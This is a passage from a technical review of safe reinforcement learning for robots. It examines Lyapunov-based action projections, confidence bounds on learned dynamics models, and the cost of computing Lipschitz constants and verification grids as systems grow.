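The actions that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a_θ is on the allowed side, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest allowed action lies on the boundary, straight back along g, so a = a_θ − λg for some positive λ. Inserting this into g · (a − a_B) = ε gives

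λ = (g · (a_θ − a_B) − ε) / (g · g).

Replacing any negative λ with zero covers both cases.

For example, if a_B = (0, 0), a_θ = (1, 1), g = (3, 4) and ε = 2, the proposed action raises the estimated cost by 7. This is 5 over the limit, so λ = 5/25 = 0.2. The corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), which raises the estimated cost by exactly 2. The 2019 text has a plus sign in front of λg, which would give (1.6, 1.8) and double the excess to 10. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the peer-reviewed version, has the correct minus sign.

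a-projection avoids the loss from averaging because the layer acts at every state the agent visits, but the straight-line approximation causes its own errors. Suppose the action is a speed v and its safety cost is v², like the energy of an impact. At a baseline speed of 1 the slope is 2, so a slack of 0.5 allows speeds up to 1.25. The true increase in cost is then 1.25² − 1 = 0.5625, which exceeds the slack by 0.0625. If this excess recurs at every step and γ is 0.99, the total can end up 6.25 over budget.

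The approximation fails if the baseline is stationary, because the slope is zero at v = 0 and the linear constraint then allows any speed. This matters because a baseline that has learned to minimise the safety cost will often choose actions at or near a minimum of that cost, where the slope is close to zero. The layer also relies on the slope of the cost critic, but training fits only the critic's values.

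The 2020 version adds a mixing weight η, so that the layer starts from (1 − η)a_θ + ηa_B instead of a_θ. This keeps the action closer to the baseline, where the linear approximation is more accurate, but it doesn't bound the error. With a stationary baseline and η = 0.5, a proposed speed of 3 becomes 1.5, and the resulting cost of 2.25 exceeds the slack of 0.5. The policies in the experiments also sample actions around a mean, while the derivation covers only deterministic actions.

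The 2019 abstract describes the algorithms as "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" for every update, and the 2020 abstract replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing". The later version also states that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they don't explicitly account for errors in the learned functions.

### Four tasks with simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested both projections in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each budget caps the average total cost of a run, so the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, is allowed to exceed its speed limit in an average of 50 of 200 steps.

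| Task | Safety cost | Steps per run | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-circle | 1 for each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-gather | 1 for each bomb collected | 15 | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) |
| Ant-gather | 1 for each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) |

Over 10 random seeds, the Lyapunov-based algorithms quickly brought their costs below the limits and kept them there. The unconstrained agents exceeded the limits, and the Lagrangian method's costs hovered around them. In many cases a-projection learned faster than θ-projection and had fewer violations. On point-circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned a much higher return but broke the constraint more often.

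These results are encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. Chow and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for each method, then reported the settings that did best on a mixture of return and constraint satisfaction. On a physical robot, the violations in the discarded trials would also have counted. In both gathering tasks, the limits for DDPG are twice those for PPO, which Chow and colleagues say could satisfy lower limits. The ant-gather arena contains only eight bombs, so unless bombs reappear after the robot collects them, no agent could exceed the DDPG limit of 10.

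The experiments also provide little evidence about how the new methods compare with CPO. Chow and colleagues named this comparison as future work in 2018, but in 2019 they used the PPO version of their own θ-projection as a stand-in for CPO, partly to avoid the computation that the line search requires. Even the comparison between the two projections is a little unclear, because the published pseudocode for θ-projection ends with an action-projection step.

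### Robot navigation

In the navigation task, a simulated wheeled robot has to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away in an office, without a map. It senses obstacles up to 5 metres away with a laser scanner, and the simulator adds noise to its observations and actions. The safety cost depends on the robot's speed during collisions, so the robot may brush against a wall but should not ram it. The limit is 100, but the formula as printed divides each step's cost by the 100 steps of a run, so the limit is hard to relate to a physical impact.

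A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before using up its collision allowance. Over 50 training runs, the Lyapunov-based methods had higher success rates than the unconstrained and Lagrangian ones. However, Chow and colleagues report that all the algorithms converged with safety costs above the limit. They attribute this to errors in the learned functions and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too conservative. The last explanation isn't very reassuring, because the method is meant to respect whatever limit the designer sets.

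In a larger simulated building, with goals up to 15 metres away, every method succeeded less often as the distance to the goal grew. The two Lyapunov-based methods still succeeded more often and had lower safety costs than the others.

Chow and colleagues then ran an a-projection policy on a Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. It covered 500 metres in a working office, repeating 12 tasks five times each. The robot avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it hadn't in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

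This shows that the policy transferred well from simulation. It doesn't test safety during training, because the robot had already learned its policy in the simulator. Even 60 runs without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 5% per run.

### Safeguard updates and a tighter budget

Chow and colleagues offer two repairs for the errors that their approximations introduce. The first is a safeguard update. When a policy goes over budget, the agent ignores the task for a while and changes θ only to reduce the safety cost:

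θ ← θ − α × (gradient of the expected safety cost).

A large step size α brings the policy back to safety quickly but may make it too cautious. The safeguard update starts only after the agent detects a violation in sampled runs, so it can't prevent that violation. Gradient descent may also get stuck before it reaches a safe policy. Chow and colleagues switched the safeguard on or off as part of their search over settings, so the published curves don't show how much of the safety came from it.

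The other repair is to train with a smaller budget, d₀(1 − δ). With a budget of 50 and δ = 0.1, the agent aims for 45 and has a margin of 5. When γ is 0.99, this margin is enough if the Lyapunov inequality fails by no more than 0.05 per step, according to the error bound for learned cost values. The smaller budget would therefore restore the guarantee if the designer had a reliable upper limit on the error, but neither version of the article provides one, so δ is another setting to tune.

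### An independent test

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) reports tests of a-projection on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals or push boxes around hazards. The researchers wrote their own version of a-projection because the original code wasn't available. They recorded the share of policies during training whose average cost was over the limit of 25. The table summarises their results for the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, Point and Car.

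| Method | Mean share of unsafe policies | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 39% | 61% |
| CPO | 55% | 10% | 89% |
| a-projection | 49% | 12% | 98% |
| Recovery rule alone | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| LBPO | 6% | 0% | 34% |

About half of the policies a-projection produced were over budget, hardly better than the Lagrangian method. On the four tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot, a-projection produced no unsafe policies but earned almost no return.

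Sikchi and colleagues built a baseline from the recovery rule alone to find out what keeps CPO and a-projection close to their limits. It optimizes only the task while the policy is within budget and switches entirely to the safeguard update when the policy is over budget. They conclude that such a rule is enough to explain the performance of both methods, but their results are less clear. The a-projection agent had fewer unsafe policies than the recovery rule on six of the eight tasks, so the Lyapunov layer seems to help, although the recovery rule earned a higher return on six of the eight.

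This was a competitor's version of the algorithm, and the results are averages over only three seeds. Sikchi and colleagues also describe a practical problem that may have hurt its performance. Each corrected policy refers to the previous one, so the agent would have to store every policy it has used. To avoid this, they used distillation, as SDQN and SDPI do, and the copying errors led to frequent violations. In a separate toy problem, violations by a-projection and CPO rose quickly as the number of samples for estimating costs fell.

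Their own method, LBPO, keeps the Lyapunov inequality but enforces it with a logarithmic penalty on the slack that an action leaves unused:

−β log(ε − [Q(x, a) − Q(x, a_B)]).

The update uses only the gradient of this penalty at the baseline, where the term in square brackets is zero and the gradient is β/ε times the gradient of Q. LBPO therefore adds a safety penalty whose weight rises as the unused budget shrinks. With β = 0.005, the weight is 0.05 when ε is 0.1, and 5 when ε is 0.001. This is a sensible way to slow down near the limit, and it takes effect before a violation, unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. LBPO then shortens the update if the learned cost critic predicts that it would break the Lyapunov constraint, so safety still depends on the critic's accuracy.

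LBPO and a-projection both need a safe starting policy, which *SCPO* (2023) describes as a serious limit on the generality of the Lyapunov approach. Sikchi and colleagues got theirs by first training on the safety cost alone. They acknowledge that this training can cause violations, and suggest starting with a simple hand-designed policy on real robots. On the task where LBPO did worst, even training on the safety cost alone didn't produce a safe policy.

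### Violations during training in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks tend to omit the two projections, so they add little evidence about them. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes CPO and the single-step safety layer, but neither of Chow and colleagues' algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe-learning methods, none of which uses a Lyapunov function, on eight simulated tasks. One of these methods, CRPO, improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise, much like the recovery rule that Sikchi and colleagues built as a baseline.

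No method in this comparison was best on every task. The main results describe the final policy after 500 million steps, so they may not reflect violations during training, which Tomilin and colleagues report separately in an appendix.

Other recent work also measures violations during training. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the average cost is over the limit and how long each method takes to recover, but it counts only after the first 30% of training. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most algorithms have trouble finding a consistently safe policy because they oscillate near the limit. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a method that uses a learned dynamics model had far fewer violations than competing methods but still had some. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes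 two methods, and in two of eight environments neither found a policy within the limit.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results. Both CPO and a new method called RL-SGF stayed safe during training on simulated robots, while a primal-dual method had significant violations. RL-SGF had no violations with a sample size of 400, and less than 0.4% with a sample size of 10. CPO did well here but poorly in Sikchi and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the difficulty of the task matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

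*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a barrier function to compute a lower bound on the probability that its agent stays safe. According to the paper, the available safe-learning algorithms do not provide such a bound. The agent still broke the safety requirement during training, mostly in the earlier stages.

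## Can the confidence bounds on learned dynamics be trusted?

The bounds for a Gaussian process are sound if the designer knows in advance how large and how rough the unknown part of the dynamics is, but there is no reliable general way to find that out. When neural networks replace the Gaussian process, researchers have to measure how often the bounds hold, and some of the rates are far too low.

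### What the band has to cover

The stability proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within βσ(x, a) of the model's prediction at all states and actions and in every round of learning.

For a Gaussian process, they use

β_n = B_g + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

- σ is the size of the measurement noise. (The model's own uncertainty, σ(x, a), is a separate quantity.)
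- γ_n is the most that n rounds of measurements could reveal about g, the unknown error of the designer's prior model. It grows with n.
- δ is the permitted probability that the band fails anywhere, ever.
- B_g is an upper limit on the norm of g, which the designer must supply before the agent collects any data.

The norm depends on the kernel, the part of a Gaussian process that determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. We can picture g as a sum of bumps, each shaped like the kernel. If the kernel has a peak of 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. A function that rises and falls quickly requires many bumps of opposite sign, so its norm can be much larger than its height. With this kernel, the norm is never smaller than the height. Far from all data, the Gaussian process predicts an error of zero with an uncertainty of 1. The band there has to reach B_g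 in both directions, so β_n is never below B_g.

Suppose B_g = 2, σ = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.01. Then β_n is about 3.6, and most of that width comes from the norm bound B_g. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises β_n only to 3.8, but increasing B_g to 10 instead raises it to 11.6.

### What β = 2 gives up

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their 2017 pendulum experiment, and they say that with this value the decrease condition holds with high probability "per-state, rather than jointly over the state space". The theorem could justify β = 2 only if the norm of g were below 2.

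A small β is tempting because it lets the grid test succeed closer to the origin. In the worked example of the halving system, the uncertainty βσ(x, a) was 0.05, and the test succeeded beyond |x| = 0.15. If that uncertainty came from β = 2, then β = 4.5 would move the threshold out to 0.275, and β = 11.6 would move it to 0.63.

A band of two standard deviations covers a Gaussian error about 95.4% of the time. If the errors at 100 grid points were independent, the band would fail at one or more of them over 99% of the time. But errors at neighbouring points are correlated, since a model that is wrong at one state is usually wrong in the same direction nearby. If the 100 points behaved like five independent ones, the band would fail somewhere about 21% of the time, and if they behaved like ten, about 37%.

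These figures also assume that the dynamics were drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The theorem instead concerns one fixed function, and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested β = 2 in that setting. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. On average, the band missed part of the function in 27% of datasets. The rate varied so much between functions that the band must have held almost always for some and failed most of the time for others. The researchers took measurements from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band, so this was largely a test of extrapolation.

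The paper then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings whose predicted performance is above a safety threshold. SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2, but never with a rigorous β and the true norm.

SafeOpt's task differs from the pendulum task, and the pendulum's model error may well have been simpler than these test functions. Still, finding that the certified region was safe for one simulated pendulum isn't enough evidence to tell a 27% failure rate from a 1% rate.

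### A tighter band that still needs the norm

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, list the 2017 article among several that choose a constant β ad hoc, and point out that the theoretical guarantees are then lost. Their alternative replaces γ_n, which covers the most informative measurements the agent could have made, with a quantity computed from the measurements it did make:

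β_n = B + R√(ln det(K_n + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ).

Here B bounds the norm, R bounds the noise, K_n is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance assumed in the model. Repeated measurements at nearly the same place add little to the determinant. In tests with 50 measurements, β ranged from an average of 4.20 for δ = 0.1 to 4.98 for δ = 0.0001, and the band contained the true function every time. The band is wider than with β = 2 but narrow enough to use. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a similar data-dependent bound for a faster approximation to a Gaussian process.

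The bounds also depend on choosing the right kernel. Its length-scale sets the distance over which the function's values stay similar, and software usually picks the value that best fits the data. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with length-scale 0.2 and modelled them with 0.5, which wrongly assumes a smoother function. At δ = 0.01, which permits a function to leave the band 1% of the time, 6 of 50 functions exceeded the permitted rate, and at δ = 0.0001, 13 did. They found no such cases when they generated the functions by a more common method, so a simulation without violations may only reflect an easy choice of test functions.

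A length-scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long, but the norm bound B then has to rise, because a function's norm depends on the length-scale. For example, a single bump with length-scale 0.5 and norm 1 has a norm of about 1.36 when measured with length-scale 0.2. The 2021 article's claim that its bound holds without change is therefore not quite right. The article also derives a band that allows for a wrong kernel. This band contained every test function, but its average width was about 95. By comparison, the function in one of the plotted examples has norm 2, so its values must lie between −2 and 2.

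Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, find a range of length-scales that probably includes the true one. They then compute the uncertainty with the shortest length-scale in that range and widen the band to cover the whole range. This avoids relying on a single best fit, which can be badly overconfident when data are scarce. But they assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose length-scale is itself drawn from a known distribution, so their probability describes a population of possible systems rather than the particular robot a designer has. They see no evident way to do the same for a fixed function with a bounded norm.

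### Where could the norm come from?

A designer can't judge a function's norm from its height or general appearance. The wave sin(2πx) never exceeds 1, but between −1 and 1 its norm is 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 under three standard kernels of increasing smoothness. For x², the norms are 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) review the known formulas for the norm and find none that gives a numerical upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats this conclusion for control problems.

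When Fiedler and colleagues gave the rigorous version of SafeOpt a norm of 2.5, which was below the true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, although δ permitted only 1%. A guess that is too high widens the confidence band until the agent can no longer certify anything new. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' theory, a bounded norm also ensures that g has a Lipschitz constant. If the designer derives that constant from too small a B_g, the grid margin will also be too small.

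Finite data give only a lower limit on the norm. The smoothest curve through the measurements has a norm no larger than that of the true function, which may have a sharp bump between two measurements. Several researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate the norm from data, as in *PACSBO* (2024). In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements and use a norm near the top of their range. By their formula, 130 random functions are enough for the estimate to exceed the true norm with probability 95%, at a confidence level of 99%.

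This method works if the true function's norm is an independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which is a strong assumption. The designer chooses how large the random functions' coefficients may be, and so guesses the size of the coefficients instead of the norm. The method worked on simulated robots and a real pendulum, so the guess can be good enough in practice.

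*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The norm of the fitted curve then approaches the true norm at a predictable rate as measurements become denser, and the method extrapolates to estimate the true norm. Its estimates were very accurate on test functions, but for sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel, the estimated upper limit of 4.49873 was slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the estimate isn't a proven bound.

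The method also needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for a function of two variables, and every point must be safe to measure. The article's control example meets these conditions because it approximates a controller that a computer can evaluate at will. They don't hold for an agent that is still learning which states are safe.

Fiedler and colleagues responded to this problem in 2024 with LoSBO, an algorithm that bases safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise instead of the norm. Suppose a controller setting has a measured score of 5, the noise is at most 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the safety threshold is 4. The true score is at least 4.8, so every setting within a distance of 0.4 is safe. The Gaussian process is used only to choose where to measure next, so β can be tuned freely. LoSBO has no guarantee that it will explore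 well, and its safety depends on the Lipschitz constant being right. But engineers can reason about a maximum rate of change, and Berkenkamp and colleagues already assume one for the dynamics.

### Neural networks in place of the Gaussian process

Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety proof holds for any well-calibrated model, so a designer can replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, using their average prediction as μ and the spread between them as σ. The designer then doesn't have to guess a norm, but can't use the formula for β either. Theory often just assumes calibration, which *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls a very common assumption. The paper notes that a bounded norm with a known kernel satisfies the assumption, and that a neural network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated.

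The designer can recalibrate a model by comparing its errors with its predicted uncertainty on held-out data and rescaling the uncertainty to match. This corrects the uncertainty on average over transitions like those in the data, but the grid test also covers states the agent may never have visited. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ensembles cover unseen data well in some examples but rarely as well as Gaussian processes. Its experiments showed no appreciable gain from using more than ten networks.

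Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the calibration of a published ensemble that simulates a four-legged robot. If a model is calibrated and its errors are Gaussian, 68% of outcomes fall within one σ of the prediction. For this ensemble, the figure was 16% one step ahead and 4.6% after 100 simulated steps. σ would have to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68% at one step, so a band with β = 2 would contain fewer than 68% of outcomes. The one-step figure is the relevant one for a Lyapunov decrease condition.

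The ensemble was much better at ranking its errors. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90, so the spread is useful for deciding where to collect data or be more careful. This ensemble was introduced for use only as a penalty during training, with no claim that it gave a calibrated interval.

Part of the problem was that the five predictors shared most of their network, so they could make the same mistakes. The published code also fed the average prediction back to all of them at each step, which kept their disagreement from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Ensembles of three separately trained networks, tested on recordings they had not seen, reached 48%.

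Rescaling σ separately for each prediction length brought one-σ coverage on the published ensemble close to 68%. But at 100 steps, the two-σ band still contained only 84% of errors instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. On unseen recordings, the rescaled band of Singh's own models met the target in only 72 of 180 checks, although coverage averaged over all of them was 67% at 100 steps. All the data came from one robot walking with one gait on flat ground, so even the unseen recordings were fairly similar to the rest. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

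Conformal calibration sets the width of the band from the errors on a separate dataset, without assuming that they are Gaussian. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies it to a robot's dynamics with a coverage target of 90%, adjusting the width to what the robot's camera shows. Without the visual information, the method could not distinguish familiar terrain from unfamiliar, and coverage on unfamiliar terrain sometimes fell below the target. Even a band that meets this target can miss about ten times in 100 steps.

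## What do Lipschitz constants and grid checks cost as systems grow?

The grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues needs exponentially more points as the number of state variables grows. It takes little computation for a pendulum but is infeasible for a running robot, even with a perfect model of the dynamics. Designers usually have only overestimates of the Lipschitz constants, and a larger constant requires a finer grid. Good bounds for a small policy network now take seconds to compute, but the dynamics are harder to bound, and some systems have no finite Lipschitz constant.

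### Counting the grid points

The grid test measures τ, the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, as the sum of the absolute differences in each state variable (the 1-norm). Suppose there are d variables, each between −1 and 1, and the grid consists of cubes of side s with a point at the centre of each. The corners of a cube are farthest from its centre. They differ from it by s/2 in every variable, so their distance is ds/2. Setting this equal to τ gives s = 2τ/d. Each axis has length 2 and therefore needs 2/s = d/τ points, so the whole grid has

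(d/τ)^d points.

The table uses τ = 0.01, the value from the halving example.

| System | Variables d | Points per axis | Grid points | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 200 | 40,000 | under a millisecond |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 26 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 600 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years |
| Half-cheetah | 18 | 1,800 | 4 × 10⁵⁸ | 10⁴² years |

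A better arrangement of points doesn't help much. The states within τ of a point fill a volume of (2τ)^d/d!, and the space has volume 2^d, so any arrangement needs at least d!/τ^d points. For the half-cheetah, that is 6 × 10⁵¹ points.

The designer can also skip points outside the level set. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, test the points in increasing order of v, so the check can stop at the first failure. In 18 dimensions, the largest ball inside the cube fills only about one three-millionth of it, but a level set of that shape and size would still contain about 10⁵² points.

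A loose Lipschitz constant multiplies the number of grid points. If the designer's value for L_Δv is ten times too large, τ has to be ten times smaller to keep the same margin L_Δv τ, so the grid needs ten times as many points along every axis. The total rises by a factor of 100 for the pendulum and 10¹⁸ for the half-cheetah.

### Bounding the policy network

L_Δv depends on the Lipschitz constants of the policy, the candidate v and the dynamics. For a neural network policy, the simplest bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layer norms, which can be computed almost instantly. This bound is valid because each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches differences by at most the matrix's norm (its largest singular value). The ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which never increases a difference.

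The bound can be far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 10 ReLU(x) − 9 ReLU(x).

The network 10·ReLU(x) − 9·ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer's weights are 1 and 1, with norm 1.41, and the second layer's are 10 and −9, with norm 13.45. Multiplying the norms gives an upper bound of about 19.

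Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, they could closely approximate the true constant with a grid search.

| Layers | Product of norms | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The true constant hardly changes with depth until the last row, while the product grows to more than a thousand times too large. Scaman and Virmaux attribute this gap to the fact that the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions, the product overestimates the constant by a factor of π for every activation layer.

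Overestimating the Lipschitz constant of a shallow policy has a moderate effect. Suppose L_v = L_f = 1 and the policy's true constant is 2, so L_Δv = 4. A fivefold overestimate, like that of the four-layer network, raises L_Δv to 12. The grid then needs 9 times as many points in two dimensions and 729 times as many in six.

### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tighter method called LipSDP. If a ReLU neuron's input changes by p, its output changes by some q between 0 and p, which is equivalent to q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP uses only this fact about each neuron. It gives each of these inequalities a non-negative weight, adds them up, and searches for the smallest L for which the sum proves that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. This search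 is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that a computer can solve to its global optimum.

In the example above, LipSDP gives 10, about half the product bound but still ten times the true constant. It can't do better because it doesn't use the biases, the numbers that determine where each neuron switches on. If the second neuron switched on at x = 1 instead of 0, the weights would be the same, but the network would have a slope of 10 between 0 and 1. Any bound computed from the weights alone must also hold for this second network.

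Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants. They call LipSDP-Network the most accurate, but it adds inequalities that link pairs of neurons, and these can be false. In the example, both neurons receive the same change in input, so the inequality forces their outputs to change equally and the bound drops to 1, which is right for the first network but wrong by a factor of ten for the second. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite a published counterexample and treat only the other two variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, as valid. A grid test that uses too small a constant can certify an unsafe region.

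Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP's bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants of networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They infer this by treating the norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true constant, which it isn't always. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and so has constant 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. The comparison does show that LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds than the earlier methods in the test.

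LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with 500 neurons in one hidden layer and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also ran it on a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' Lipschitz bounds, which loses some accuracy.

Xu and Sivaranjani replaced the single large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. By their estimates, doubling the number of layers multiplies the computation LipSDP needs by 16 but only doubles the computation for their method. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers. Their fastest version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula at each layer instead of an optimisation and handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in under 16 seconds.

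*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE-Fast usually gives looser bounds than the slower version, while another method, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's best bound by rewriting the problem in terms of eigenvalues. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than the product of norms. This matters for image classifiers, but the pendulum policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues, with 64 hidden neurons, is far below the sizes at which LipSDP becomes slow.

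These methods measure distance with the Euclidean norm, while the grid test uses the 1-norm. The designer can convert a policy's Lipschitz constant to the 1-norm by multiplying it by the square root of the number of outputs. This factor is 1 for a pendulum with one motor and about 2.4 for the half-cheetah, which has six motors.

The same methods apply to a neural network candidate. Richards and colleagues define v(x) as the squared length of a network's output φ(x). On the level set v ≤ 1, that output has length at most 1, so v's Lipschitz constant there is at most twice that of φ. If the estimate for φ is too large, this bound for v is too large by the same factor. The construction also rules out ordinary ReLU neurons, because these map many different inputs to zero. It allows leaky ReLU, but in tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, leaky ReLU networks had larger constants than ReLU networks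 of the same shape.

### Exact constants and their limits

A ReLU network is linear on each region of its input space where no neuron switches on or off, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among these regions. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes it on a chosen set of inputs by solving an optimisation problem with an on/off variable for each neuron. This is difficult because the number of on/off patterns can double with each added neuron.

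Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no algorithm can be fast on all such networks unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that for three-layer networks, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard to compute even when the network has few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) considers networks with a single input. With a few neurons per layer, such a network can repeatedly fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and about 30 folds produce a billion linear pieces. The paper proves that no fast algorithm can always get within 5% of the true constant unless P = NP.

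These theorems are about worst-case networks, so a particular small policy may still be easy to analyse. LipSDP is consistent with them because its bound can be loose.

### The dynamics have no weights to inspect

The grid proof assumes that the designer knows L_f, which is a property of the physical system. This is reasonable for a simple machine. For a pendulum half a metre long and a time step of 0.01 seconds, gravity's effect on angular speed in one step differs between two states by at most 0.01 × 9.81/0.5, or about 0.2, per radian of difference in angle. This makes L_f about 1.2, as long as the motor's effect in one step is small. An engineer who knows only that the pendulum is at least 0.4 metres long can use 1.25.

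For a more complicated machine, the designer might estimate L_f from data by taking the steepest slope between any two measured transitions. Without noise, this gives a lower bound, but the grid test needs an upper bound. Scaman and Virmaux compared the two approaches on neural networks, using a grid search and a lower bound computed from 15,000 two-dimensional training points. The estimate from the data was too low by 5% to 41%, with the largest error on the deepest network. In 18 dimensions, 15,000 points would leave almost all of the space unexplored.

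Noise can also push the estimate up. If two states are 0.01 apart and each measurement is off by up to 0.005, the measured slope can be wrong by 1 in either direction. If a learned neural network model replaces the system, LipSDP bounds the slope of the model, but the real system may be steeper where the model has no data.

A system that makes contact with the ground may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball falls at 1 metre per second and bounces back up at 0.5 metres per second, and ignore gravity during a time step of 0.01 seconds. If the ball starts the step at a height of 0.0101 metres, it is still falling at the end, but if it starts at 0.0099 metres, it has already bounced. The starting heights differ by 0.0002 metres and the final velocities by 1.5 metres per second, a ratio of 7,500. Halving the difference in height doubles the ratio, so the ratio has no upper limit.

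Replacing the hard ground with a stiff spring makes the constant finite but large. For a 1-kilogram foot on a spring of stiffness 10,000 newtons per metre, L_f is about 85. With the other constants from the halving example, L_Δv rises from 2.5 to about 129, so a six-dimensional grid with the same margin would need more than ten billion times as many points.

### Local constants and uneven grids

The grid proof compares each state only with its nearest grid point, so the Lipschitz constants need to hold only in that small neighbourhood. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local constants for v in their 2017 experiment and report that this greatly sped up exploration without affecting the guarantee.

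In the halving system with v(x) = x², for example, the slope of v is at most 2 between −1 and 1, so L_Δv = 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, and with τ = 0.01 the margin is 0.05 everywhere. Since v falls by 0.75x² in one step, a perfect model passes the test only where |x| > 0.26. But the slope of v is only about 0.2 near x = 0.1, so with a separate constant for each grid cell, the model passes wherever |x| > 0.061.

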